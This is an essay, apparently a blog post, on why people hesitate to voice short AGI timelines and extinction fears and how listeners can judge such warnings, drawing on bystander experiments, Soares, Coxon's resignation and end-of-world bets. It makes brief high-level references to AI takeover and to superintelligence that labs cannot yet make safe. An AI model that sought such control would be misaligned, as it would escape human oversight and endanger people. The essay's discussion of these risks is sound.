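In 1968, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley tested how people react to a possible danger when others are watching. Participants filled in a questionnaire in a small room, some alone and others with two strangers. After a few minutes, the experimenters released white smoke through a vent in the wall and watched through a one-way mirror as it filled the room, according to a college textbook from CNM. In one version, the strangers were actors who glanced at the smoke and then went back to their questionnaires, according to Macmillan's psychology textbook.

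| Who was in the room | How often someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One participant alone | 75% |
| Three real participants | 38% (three groups out of eight) |
| One participant and two calm actors | 10% |

The middle figure, 38%, is a bigger drop than it looks. If three people each had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke and decided independently, at least one would report it about 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). For that to fall to 38%, each person's chance would have to fall to about 15%. Eight groups is a small sample, but chance alone could hardly produce a gap that size.

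The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance. Each person notices the smoke and isn't sure what it means. Nobody wants to panic over nothing, so each keeps a calm face while checking how the others are reacting. All three may be worried, but each takes the others' calm as evidence that the smoke is harmless and goes on writing.

*Bystander Apathy*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives a second standard explanation, diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone hopes that someone else will act first. Another experiment from the same period, in which participants heard someone having a seizure, suggests that this also matters. All of the participants who thought they were the only listener got up to help, 85% of them within a minute. Of those who thought four other people were listening, only 31% had tried to help by the time the seizure ended. Fear of looking foolish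 can't easily explain the difference, because the other listeners couldn't see how a participant responded.

Both explanations could apply to someone who privately expects AGI in 2029. They may keep quiet because saying so would embarrass them, or because they assume that governments and famous scientists would be doing more if AGI were that close. The comparison works less well for relatives and other non-specialists, who may never have seen the evidence that worries a researcher and are more like people in another building who hear about the smoke by phone.

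### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

Yudkowsky applied the experiment to AI in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He argued that because most fire alarms are false, an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. Yet people who sit still when they see smoke will leave the building when an alarm rings. If they were hesitating because a fire seemed unlikely, they should hesitate more at the alarm. Yudkowsky concluded that they are afraid of looking foolish and mistake this feeling for doubt about the fire. An alarm helps because everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it too. This common knowledge lets people leave without losing face.

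He then argued that AGI will never have such an alarm, because people will always be able to argue about the signs. In 1901, two years before they flew, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one. If the people doing the work can't foresee a breakthrough, outsiders are even less likely to. This argument is also a problem for short timelines, since Yudkowsky thought people can rarely predict when a breakthrough will come more than a year or two ahead.

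Yudkowsky also described a conference panel at which most of the famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He inferred that "very far off" was the respectable answer and that nobody had worked it out from a model of progress. This is one anecdote from a man with a strong view on the question, but it shows that experts, like laypeople, may have had a social reason to give a distant date.

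In *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts accepted that shame makes people less cautious but thought that Yudkowsky was wrong about alarms. She pointed to a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which a participant with calm companions stayed put even though a fire alarm was ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do, and left readily when a person in a vest told them to. Grace suspects that alarms work partly by waking people up, partly through authority, and partly by giving nervous people something to cite other than their own fear. In 2021, for example, it was easier to ask a friend "have you seen GPT-3 though?" than to admit that AI seemed scary.

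Her second objection was that people often become worried about a danger without any single alarm, as they did about climate change, the ozone hole and early genetic engineering. She argued that concern usually rises in small steps. For example, one person asks lightly whether anyone else can smell something, another sniffs and sounds slightly more worried, and a third gets up to look. Concern can also fall in small steps. Grace and some colleagues once heard an enormous bang in a foreign city. The others joked about it and changed the subject, while she quietly looked for news on her phone.

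Whether anyone in a group voices worry about AI can depend on one person's willingness to speak first. For example, five colleagues might be equally worried but differ in how readily they say so. The first will speak unprompted, the second will speak if one other person has, the third if two have, and so on, so all five end up speaking. If the first colleague also needed one other person to go first, nobody would speak, although the group would be just as worried. An outsider who judged the two groups by what they said would think they held opposite views.

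Grace also questioned whether the silent group is the one making the mistake. The experimenters' smoke was harmless, and people alone may overreact to things that a group would sensibly ignore. When Latané and Darley asked participants why they had stayed, they didn't mention embarrassment but said they had decided it wasn't a fire. Some thought it was steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two suggested a "truth gas" to make them answer honestly. Grace thinks people might talk themselves into such explanations to avoid looking scared. But if the same thing happens with AI, a calm colleague isn't necessarily hiding any fear, and asking them to be brave won't help.

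The events of autumn 2026 partly support both Yudkowsky and Grace. Experts could reasonably dispute METR's report on Anthropic, much as Yudkowsky predicted. But forecasters changed their predicted dates within days, and a large share of the public was already worried about extinction. Neither group had waited for an undeniable sign, which fits Grace's account better.

### The cocktail-party version

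Many people avoid the embarrassment by softening what they say. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI start-up, admitted to this in his February 2026 essay "Something Big Is Happening". In the shorter version that Fortune published, *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), he wrote that he had been giving the people in his life "the polite, cocktail-party version" and that the honest version "sounds like I've lost my mind".

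He compared the moment to February 2020, when anyone stockpiling toilet paper because of a distant virus seemed to have spent too long in a strange corner of the internet. Three weeks later they looked sensible. The comparison is comforting for people who feel odd about their beliefs, but it relies on a case in which the odd people were right. Plenty of people who stockpiled supplies for other disasters kept looking odd because those disasters never came.

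Shumer's honest version was mostly about jobs. He wrote that AI now did all the technical work of his own job, and that law, finance, medicine and other office professions would have the same experience within one to five years. He also gave readers something useful to do, advising them to pay $20 a month for a good model, experiment with it for an hour a day, and build up some savings. The version published in Fortune doesn't mention human extinction. So although Shumer feared that his honest version would make him sound mad, it was much milder than what many people with short timelines believe.

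Shumer's essay reportedly drew more than 80 million views, according to Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening*, though a view on social media can be a glance. Siegler, in *Love It If We Made It*, praised it as digestible enough for ordinary readers to discuss around the dinner table. Brown, in *AI Industry's Big Flaw*, complained more broadly that nobody in the industry "speaks normie". Another blogger shared the essay's opening in a post called *Matt* and said that Shumer had written the post the blogger wanted to write. Sharing someone else's essay is a low-risk way to raise the subject, since the person who shares it can back away from it if friends laugh.

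Some critics thought Shumer's essay went too far. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that’s the only thing Matt Shumer got right*, agreed that AI can complete complex tasks at record speed but called his tone and other conclusions irresponsible and unproductive. Coogan, in *AI Is Not Covid*, liked parts of the essay but disagreed with the pandemic comparison. Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, complained that the evidence was almost entirely personal. He also pointed out that a virus spreads regardless of human institutions, while markets, regulation, purchasing rules and legal liability affect how quickly people adopt AI.

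Pavón's point about institutions is a good reason to doubt that most office jobs will change within a few years, and Shumer accepted that the effects would take time to spread. It's a weaker objection to an intelligence explosion, because an AI company can use its own models for research without waiting for customers to adopt them. Shumer had feared sounding mad, but all of these critics took him seriously enough to argue with him, and they mostly treated him as someone who exaggerates.

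### Soares's case for courage

Softening one's stated fears about AI may fail even as a tactic. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that more people should state their real fears, loudly and often. Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, thinks listeners are very good at noticing how a speaker feels, so they will treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it. They are more likely to see an obvious and serious threat if the speaker treats it as one.

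Soares describes a dinner with an elected official where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern any of them raised was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The guests had been softening their views for the official, who replied that his or her own worries were much bigger and included superintelligence wiping out humanity in a process that could start within three years.

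Soares also thinks that softened claims make people suspicious. He had advised the drafters of California's SB 1047 to be much more explicit about extinction. The final bill more or less asked AI companies to file annual safety reports, and the governor vetoed it. Around this time, prominent Republicans described AI regulation as a gift to China or to established companies. Soares concluded that they had never understood the bill was about extinction, and that asking for annual reports to prevent everyone's death looks fishy. A friend who had helped write the bill thought instead that it was slightly too controversial and might have passed if weaker. Soares admitted that the veto fits both views.

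His newer evidence was the praise for his book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals before publication, and five praised it strongly. MIRI's post also reports that few of the celebrities they emailed replied, and that most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment. The endorsements show that some respected people will support a blunt message, but not how many others it puts off. The message test with American voters, in which extinction came last, suggests that it could be quite a few.

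Several comments on the forum copy of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* object to bluntness on better grounds than that it is rude. One commenter argued that speakers should never act as if a claim is obvious when the listener doesn't find it obvious. Listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots, and they lose the chance to ask why anyone would believe the claim. The commenter recommended stating the fear plainly while admitting that much of it may not be obvious. Soares agreed that nobody should pretend.

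Another worry was that people have learned to ignore arguments that a tiny chance of an enormous disaster deserves their attention, since they hear them from many people with many causes. Soares replied that he considers phrases like "even if the chance is very small" cowardly when the speaker thinks the chance is large. He preferred sentences like "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death," which is honest only from people who believe it. Another commenter, who did not share the belief in the book's title, said that they should work out which weaker claim they do believe and say that without shame.

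As one commenter put it, people who warn about AI can lose the argument or never get to have it. Blunt claims make losing more likely because they attract ridicule and enemies, while cautious claims may leave politicians agreeing politely and doing nothing. Comparing these two risks seems the most useful way to decide how blunt to be, because the answer depends on the audience. An official who has never thought about superintelligence needs a reason to start, but one who has already heard many warnings may need better evidence.

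One commenter suggested starting with jobs and deepfakes and moving on to extinction later. Someone who had spent about a year at PauseAI, which campaigns to pause AI development, replied explaining why they had given up on this approach. The group had asked the organisers of an 80,000-member Facebook group for artists opposed to generative AI to share its material, and nobody took it up. PauseAI's copyright campaigns also got little attention. This is only one campaigner's experience, but it is evidence about how people behaved, whereas the message tests mostly measured what people said.

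The longest argument was about whether to call the staff of AI companies evil. Supporters thought that anyone who wouldn't do so would seem not to believe their own warnings. An alignment researcher at OpenAI answered that comparisons with Nazis made him less inclined to talk to the people making them. Many people who worry about AI have friends, relatives or housemates at these companies. They may have the most to lose when they voice their worries to a close friend who builds AI.

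### Grave claims in a calm voice

Soares wrote about people who hide what they believe. In November 2026, Wennerberg described the opposite problem, in which researchers said alarming things outright but didn't seem to mean them. Evan Hubinger had introduced his estimate of the chance of extinction with the words "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Wennerberg thought Hubinger sounded like someone sharing a fun fact, such as that many of his colleagues play the card game Magic: The Gathering.

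He thought Buck Shlegeris had made the opposite mistake by putting his warning about the coming year in a long post full of dry qualifications. Joe Bernstein, a New York Times reporter, wondered what goes on in the mind of someone who thinks the apocalypse is near and responds with a lengthy, carefully worded post.

The smoke experiment helps explain why tone matters. A stranger who reads that there is a one in five chance of disaster within a year also notices the tone, and a calm tone normally means that things are fine. The researcher is like someone who points out the smoke while looking as calm as the actors in the experiment. Wennerberg says that he would be out of his mind if he believed in such odds, and he asks why researchers struggle to convince people that they believe them.

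Researchers can reasonably defend this flat, qualified tone. They have to stay calm to think clearly about a frightening subject for years, and their caveats often make a claim more accurate. Shlegeris was also blunter than the criticism suggests, since he said that readers might be "dead or enslaved". He was responding to a technical forecast, and other specialists are used to reading probabilities in a flat tone. But the same post also reaches reporters and strangers, who may not be. Short timelines make this harder to avoid, because a claim about next year is more newsworthy.

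Speakers who stay calm seem insincere, but showing more fear makes them seem unstable. Members of the protest group Stop AI have chained themselves to the gates of OpenAI's headquarters, and some lived in homeless shelters so they could campaign. Wennerberg says that nobody could accuse them of not believing what they say, but also that they seem to have been driven a little mad. It may help to mention the fear in one plain sentence and then give the evidence calmly, although nobody in this debate has tested that.

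Wennerberg's other explanation is that some researchers secretly enjoy the drama of fighting a machine apocalypse. This is speculation about people's private feelings, and it doesn't affect whether their forecasts are right, but some listeners will probably still suspect it.

### Whether 2026 made it cheaper to speak

Saying this seems to have become less risky, especially for senior people in AI. By the autumn, Anthropic's chief executive and Paul Christiano were warning the public under their own names. Hubinger could state his estimate of the odds of extinction while working at Anthropic, although at least one colleague resigned before speaking out.

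Warnings from prominent people also help those with no standing of their own. Grace wrote that a famous scientist announcing that AI is a problem works more like a fire alarm than a technical result does, because someone else has taken responsibility for the judgement. A worried teacher can now quote the chief executive of an AI company instead of describing a private fear. But listeners who see such warnings as a marketing stunt will take the quote as advertising.

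Politicians now take less of a political risk in voicing worry about AI than they did. In mid-2025, MIRI knew of members of Congress who praised Soares's book in private, but none had been willing to endorse it in public. The polls of autumn 2026 suggest that many voters share the worry. If many of these voters assume they are unusual, as people in the smoke experiment might have, publicising the polls could make them more willing to speak. But the polls didn't measure what people thought their neighbours believed.

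In some circles, saying this still invites ridicule. Earlier in the autumn, or not long before, Wennerberg went to a talk by Paris Marx, the left-wing technology critic, and asked why people who fear extinction and people who oppose data centres have so little to do with each other. The audience laughed. They already disliked AI companies, so they weren't defending the technology. Grace had noticed that fears often become signs of political allegiance, which makes them easy to express among allies and embarrassing elsewhere. At that talk, it was normal to worry about a data centre's effects but not about extinction.

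Ordinary people with short timelines have probably gained the least, because the polls show wide agreement that AI poses a danger, but not about how soon. Someone who believes that AI might destroy humanity one day could still apply to law school and resent hearing from a friend that they will never practise law.

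## Who gains from the warning, and how can a listener judge it?

Talking about short timelines can lose people friends or damage their reputation, but it can also bring them money, attention and status. Listeners who notice these rewards may dismiss the whole warning as a sales pitch, even though motives are a poor guide to whether the predicted date is right, since neither honesty nor having something to sell determines how well someone forecasts. Listeners can more easily judge whether speakers mean what they say, and the best evidence is often what the speakers have given up to say it.

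### What a near date can earn

AI companies have the most money at stake. Investors will pay more for a company if they expect its profits sooner. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a profit earned in 2028 is worth about five times as much today as the same profit earned in 2045. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, has suggested that executives who say AGI is near or already here may simply want to raise their companies' valuations, according to Futurism's *AI Expert Says It's Time to Stop Freaking Out About AI*. He also pointed out that Anthropic's chief executive warns of mass job losses, while the company's own researchers found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022. That finding is a good reason not to assume the losses have already begun, but it can't refute a forecast about the next few years.

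Predicting a near date probably helps a company recruit too. An engineer with several job offers may prefer the company that says it is about to build the most important technology in history, especially if part of the pay is in shares. But the same message can drive people away if they come to think the technology is too dangerous to build.

Safety groups compete for donations, and a disaster expected in 2029 is a better reason to give this year than one expected in 2070. Marcus guesses that people who warn of extinction have raised close to a billion dollars or more. A listener can't judge their sincerity from their fundraising, because a group that truly expected disaster in 2029 would ask for money just as urgently as one that was exaggerating.

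A person's timeline can also affect their status. Judging by Yudkowsky's conference panel, described in the last section, "very far off" was once the respectable answer among famous AI researchers. In some AI safety circles today, someone who predicts AGI in 2045 has to defend the estimate. A young researcher who wants to work for people who expect AGI in 2028 has a reason to find their arguments convincing, and may never notice that incentive. Such pressure can shift a whole group's beliefs without anyone lying.

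### Taylor's "AI Timelines Scam"

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, made a harsh version of this case in her 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam*. She described an AI organisation that claimed AGI would probably come within twenty years, and that many of its reasons had to stay secret because they could help others build AGI sooner. A colleague replied that this was a really good lie because nobody could disprove it.

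Taylor argued that optimistic predictions attract funding. In 2009, the neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted that scientists could simulate a human brain within ten years. The European Union later backed his Human Brain Project with a budget of over a billion euros, but the project did not produce a simulated brain. Fear of falling behind can also increase funding. In the 1980s, Japan's Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build intelligent computers, alarmed other governments into spending more on AI before the project failed. Most people have to rely on what others tell them about AI, so if predicting short timelines brings in money, the predictions they hear will lean toward short timelines.

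Some readers objected that "scam" suggests deliberate deceit, when the same pressures could affect sincere people. Defenders of short timelines also have an honest reason to dwell on early dates. If a danger might come in five years or in thirty, the early case leaves less time to prepare, so it makes sense to work on it first even if it is less likely. Taylor's argument is about how far to trust the people making predictions, so it can't show that AGI is far away. By 2026, even the cautious panel of the Forecasting Research Institute gave roughly a one in five chance of AGI, very strictly defined, by 2039, the end of the twenty years that Taylor's colleague had laughed at.

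Her complaint about secrecy is still a good one. Anthropic defended its redactions of METR's evidence with almost exactly the reason she distrusted. But METR's researchers saw the redacted material and could say whether their conclusions depended on it. Outsiders still have to trust someone, but they don't have to rely only on a company with shares to sell.

### Why alarming dates spread

Short timelines would dominate public discussion even if every forecaster were honest and had nothing to gain. Several people made this argument in a 2025 LessWrong discussion about what people worried about AI should do if 2028 arrives and little has changed. Surprising predictions get more attention on social media, so an outsider mostly sees dates between 2027 and 2029 and assumes they are typical of AI safety researchers' forecasts.

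The scenario *AI 2027* is a good example. It had its own website with elaborate animation, and somebody made a YouTube video about it. A footnote on the front page said that the authors' median dates were somewhat later than 2027, but many more people will have seen the title than the footnote.

A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose 100 sincere forecasters each write a post, and 10 of them expect AGI in 2028, 30 in 2033 and 60 in 2045. If readers share each 2028 post twenty times, each 2033 post four times and each 2045 post once, the 2028 posts get 200 shares, the 2033 posts 120 and the 2045 posts 60. More than half of what a casual reader sees would then be 2028 posts, although only a tenth of the forecasters expect AGI that year.

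Predicted dates can also move closer as people repeat them. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote on 9 September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10% "within the next decade", or by 2036. The day before, his colleague Jacob Coxon had written that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, without giving a probability. Twelve days later, The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) put the chance above 10% by the next football World Cup, in 2030. If Hubinger's risk were spread evenly over the ten years, only a little more than a third of it would fall before the World Cup. The change didn't require deliberate exaggeration, because Hubinger's number and Coxon's date were in the news together and made a better headline when combined.

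One person in the LessWrong discussion accepted that extra attention to early dates might be justified for strategic reasons, but doubted that social media would produce the right amount, or even the right order of magnitude. They suggested correcting for the bias first and then deciding how much extra attention the early dates deserve. Surveys help correct for it because the organisers choose whom to ask before knowing the answers. Surveys can still be biased because some people decline to take part, but they count every answer equally, however undramatic.

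### Does fear of extinction sell AI?

Paris Marx, the technology critic whose audience laughed at Wennerberg's question, thinks the warnings mainly serve the companies. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, Marx doubts that the industry can be trusted to describe where its technology is heading. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* makes the related point that enthusiasts and doomsayers both end up proclaiming how powerful AI is. People who hear that AI might destroy the world may also assume it can handle ordinary work such as accounting.

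If fear were simply good advertising, though, other companies should use it too. Nvidia sells the chips that nearly every AI developer needs, so its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has as much reason as anyone to make AI sound powerful. Yet he and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg have argued against broad slowdowns, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*. Marx could answer that the current leaders might welcome strict rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, while Nvidia loses sales if everyone slows down. This is plausible, but it changes the claim from fear selling AI to fear helping some companies get useful regulation.

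The warnings also include claims that no advertiser would want to make. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger backed Coxon and added that Anthropic has no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Calling a product extraordinarily powerful might win customers, but admitting that you don't know how to control the next version gives them a reason to worry about relying on it.

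Anthropic's draft share prospectus is weaker evidence. Reuters and the Financial Times saw a leaked copy, which warned that the company's work could pose "existential risks to humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly because investors may sue over one they left out. So the warning could reflect real fear or only legal caution.

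Some people who give these warnings have little to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 so he could speak more freely about the technology's dangers. He was at the end of a long career and could afford to leave, but the theory that such warnings are hype doesn't explain why he would quit the company whose products he was supposedly promoting. The theory is an even worse fit for the Stop AI protesters who lived in homeless shelters so they could campaign.

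In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) see no contradiction in suggesting both that AI bosses may be trying to fool the public and that AI may still kill us all. After Coxon resigned, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he agreed with him much more than he disagreed, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then backed Amodei's call to slow down. A listener could take this as clever marketing or as a confession. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book about prediction, also takes a mixed view, telling The Irish Times that for some people the warnings might be a marketing strategy "at least in part".

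The hype objection is a good reason to distrust a chief executive who says his own models will soon be superhuman, but it doesn't explain well why people with no shares say the same. In Marcus's version of the objection, every warning brings in more investment, whatever the speaker's motives.

### What Jacob Coxon gave up

A believer and a fraud can both predict advanced AI by 2028, so a listener can't tell them apart by the prediction alone. Economists look instead for costly signals, which are acts that would demand too great a sacrifice from someone who didn't believe what they were saying. Resigning just before a payout could be one.

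Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He insisted that this was not a marketing stunt, and said that executives and senior researchers tend to soften their fears in public to sound sensible. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees must stay for six before they own any of their shares, so he left with none. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told her. Other researchers had resigned over safety, but they had worked for years and had presumably secured their shares.

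Coxon would have received those shares if he had stayed silent for two more months, so leaving looks like good evidence that he meant what he said. It isn't conclusive, because an outsider who doesn't know what the shares were worth can't tell how much he gave up. His thread also had over 115 million views by the next day, and he was soon on national television. Someone who wanted a career as a public critic might consider that publicity a good trade for the shares. Coxon also still owned shares in OpenAI. If Marcus is right that frightening talk attracts investment, the warning could have made those shares more valuable, though they would probably lose value if it led to strict regulation.

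Critics attacked Coxon almost at once. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) said that he had spent less than two months at Anthropic. Mills, citing Coxon's own account, gives four months, and Marcus called the claims of a short tenure lies. Townhall also reported that Coxon had received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from a foundation linked to Dustin Moskovitz, a billionaire who funds campaigns for AI regulation and has invested in Anthropic. Three well-known advocates of AI safety, including Daniel Kokotajlo, reposted the thread within fifteen minutes. Some commentators called it a political operation for the Democrats, but Marcus saw no real evidence of that.

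The most awkward claim came from the news site Pirate Wires, which reported that a communications firm linked to AI safety advocates had been helping to arrange Coxon's media appearances. A Fox News host had earlier asked him whether he worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out", and he had answered, "Not at all." Pirate Wires cited two unnamed people and an email sent to book him for an interview the day after he resigned, according to Asianet Newsable's summary. Neither he nor the firm immediately responded. Coxon may have thought the host was asking about his decision to resign rather than about who booked the interviews. If the report is accurate, his denial is a better reason to doubt him than the firm's help, because many honest people would want professional advice before speaking to millions of viewers.

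Ben Goertzel, a veteran AGI researcher, offers a more useful criticism in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He thinks Coxon's fear is heartfelt but says Coxon already believed in AI doom before joining either company. If so, what Coxon saw inside didn't convert him, and his resignation gives outsiders less new information about AI than it first seemed to. He could still be a good witness to what his colleagues say in private, and the reply from Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, supports him on that point.

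### Sincere and still wrong

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepts that Coxon, after about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, was well placed to describe what people there believe, and he thinks many of them do hold those beliefs. But he sees little reason to think that people who are good at training models also understand how the wider world works, including how wars work. He complains that journalists rarely distinguish between these two kinds of knowledge.

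Marcus also objects that he has never seen anyone who predicts human extinction explain convincingly how machines would kill every last human, even if they were superintelligent and wanted power. He thinks *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the best attempt but is weakest on this point. This is a serious objection to certainty, but it is less effective against Hubinger, who said only that the chance is above 10%, a less confident claim than Marcus's own title. A listener can find every detailed story unconvincing and still not be sure that none of them could happen.

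Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, who studies the security risks of new technology, doubts that numerical estimates of extinction risk are forecasts. The Los Angeles Times quotes him as saying they are "better understood as prophecies", because each relies on untestable assumptions about how events would lead to extinction. He and his colleagues looked at nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate, and concluded that they couldn't rule out extinction but that anyone trying to cause it would face major obstacles. Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" while admitting that nobody really knows how to produce a sensible estimate.

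Forecasters who have less at stake don't agree either. In her book, Véliz compares two forecasts. Nine expert forecasters gave a 30.5% chance that AI kills most of humanity by 2200, while 89 superforecasters and other experts gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. She suspects that the lower figure is closer to the truth but thinks the spread mostly shows that nobody knows. Part of the gap arises because the forecasts are about different events, with deadlines a century apart. Dishonesty can't explain the rest, since nobody has suggested that either group was lying.

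A costly signal can be strong evidence that a speaker is sincere but weak evidence that the speaker is right. Suppose a listener initially thinks an insider who warns of disaster is as likely to be insincere as sincere. One in ten sincere insiders would give up their shares to give the warning, but only one in a hundred insincere ones would. If the insider gives up the shares, the chance that they are sincere rises from 50% to about 91%. Now suppose sincere warnings of this kind come true 20% of the time and insincere ones 10% of the time. The chance that the warning is right rises only from 15% to 19%. These numbers are made up, but the increase in the chance that the warning is right will be small whenever sincere people are not much better at forecasting than insincere ones.

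### Betting on the end of the world

Bets are another way to measure how strongly someone holds a belief. An ordinary bet on human extinction can't work, because nobody would be left to collect. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan, who finds the fear of AI fanciful, made a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky that avoids this problem. Caplan paid him $100 at the start, which Yudkowsky could spend before any extinction (Caplan 2017). Yudkowsky has to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030.

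Let *p* be Yudkowsky's probability that AI ends the world by 2030. He gains $100 for certain and loses $200 if the world survives, so his expected gain before interest is 100 − 200 × (1 − *p*). This is positive only when *p* is above 50%. On these terms, he should accept only if he thinks AI is more likely than not to end the world by 2030.

But Yudkowsky gets the money almost thirteen years before he might have to repay it. If he discounts future money at *r* a year above inflation, the break-even probability over *n* years falls to 1 − (1 + *r*)ⁿ / 2. In a later post, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan describes a second bet, in which he paid Greg Colburn $250 and will get $500 back, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the same date. That bet has less than four years to run, so interest matters much less.

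| Interest rate above inflation | Break-even for Yudkowsky (13 years) | Break-even for Colburn (4 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 4% | 17% | 42% |
| 5.5% | About 0% | 38% |

At 5.5% interest, Yudkowsky's bet is a fair loan that someone who expected no disaster could accept. The bet therefore doesn't prove that he put the chance of doom by 2030 above one half.

Someone who expects the world to end and wants to spend $100 first could also take it from their savings. If the world survives, they lose that money and whatever it would have earned. Whatever they believe about AI, Caplan's money is a better deal only if their savings would have more than doubled by 2030. By this reasoning, Colburn took a loan at 19% or more above inflation. Unless he had neither savings nor cheaper credit, he probably did it to show that he was serious. He has also made a similar bet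 with someone else for €10,000, enough that losing it would hurt.

The sums in the Caplan bets are so small that reputation probably matters more than money. Yudkowsky will have publicly lost to a well-known sceptic if the world survives, and nobody will be alive to credit him if it doesn't. Accepting a bet that can only damage his reputation is decent evidence that he believes his own warning. Caplan takes a risk too, because someone who really expects the world to end has little reason to save the money to repay him.

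Losing the bet wouldn't show that Yudkowsky's timeline was wrong, either, because Caplan wins if biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth. A superhuman AI could arrive in 2028 and behave well, or take over and leave some people alive, and Yudkowsky would still owe $200.

People can avoid these problems by betting on an outcome that would leave both sides alive to settle the bet. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records one such bet, made in August 2026, in which the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked a total of $60,000 on AI bringing explosive economic growth. They win if US output per person, after inflation, rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. Because the rise is measured from the previous peak, a recovery from a deep recession won't count. If they win, the economist Benjamin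 Moll and one other person will owe them $240,000. Nobody pays in advance, and the stakes rise with inflation.

At these four-to-one odds, the MacAskill side breaks even if explosive growth has a 20% chance. They may want a somewhat higher chance than that, because an extra $40,000 will matter less to them if everyone is getting rich. Still, MacAskill could reasonably accept the bet while thinking explosive growth is unlikely, so the bet shows only that he takes the possibility seriously.

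Some people who expect AGI soon say they have bet on it by buying Nvidia shares. This puts their own money at risk, but it also gives them a reason to talk up AI. A listener impressed by the investment should trust their later public forecasts a little less.

### Reasons to say that AGI is far away

People can also benefit from long timelines. A company that wants to avoid regulation benefits if officials think the danger is decades away. An employee who helps to build powerful AI may feel less troubled by the work if their median estimate for its arrival is 2050. Researchers with ten-year projects and universities that offer five-year degrees would rather not hear that there may not be time for the work to prove useful. Véliz says that predictions are often "wishful". Wishful thinking could also favor long timelines, because most people want the world to last.

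Critics also have audiences to keep. Marcus and Marx are known for their scepticism, and readers who subscribed for it may leave if either of them announces that superintelligence is two years away. That incentive is not evidence against their arguments, just as a $20,000 scholarship is not evidence against Coxon's.

Because both sides have incentives, it helps to look for statements that go against the speaker's own interest. Marcus weakens his own case when he grants that the companies' fear is often sincere and that superintelligence will presumably arrive eventually. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors, and that he worried about what the pressure to race would do later. This admission made his story less dramatic, and it is one of the easiest parts of the story to believe.

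## Can the warning speed up the race it warns about?

A warning about powerful AI can speed up its development even if the speaker is sincere and right. The claim that AI could do almost any job by 2028 is alarming, but it is also a reason to buy shares, start a national programme or apply for work at the leading company. The speaker hopes people will respond to the danger, but some will respond only to the opportunity. Both responses occurred in 2026, when more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked for a way to slow down and the US president refused because he wanted to beat China.

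### Why a near date pushes both ways

A hypothetical official can slow down her country's AI companies or let them race a rival country. She thinks a rival victory would be half as bad as an AI catastrophe, and that slowing down would raise the rival's chance of winning by 30 percentage points. To her, that is as bad as a 15-point increase in the risk of catastrophe, so she will slow down only if doing so cuts the risk by more than 15 points. If she thinks there is no risk of catastrophe, she will let the companies race.

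An agreement could change her mind. If both countries slow down and each can verify that the other has, the rival's chance might rise by only 4 points, and she would then slow down for any cut in risk above 2 points. The numbers are only an example, but they illustrate why people who want to slow AI down care so much about verification.

The same official has little reason to act if she expects such AI in 2060, because a year's delay now will barely affect who builds it first or how safe it is. If she expects it in 2028, both questions are urgent, and her choice depends on whether she fears AI or the rival more.

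### From an essay to a hedge fund

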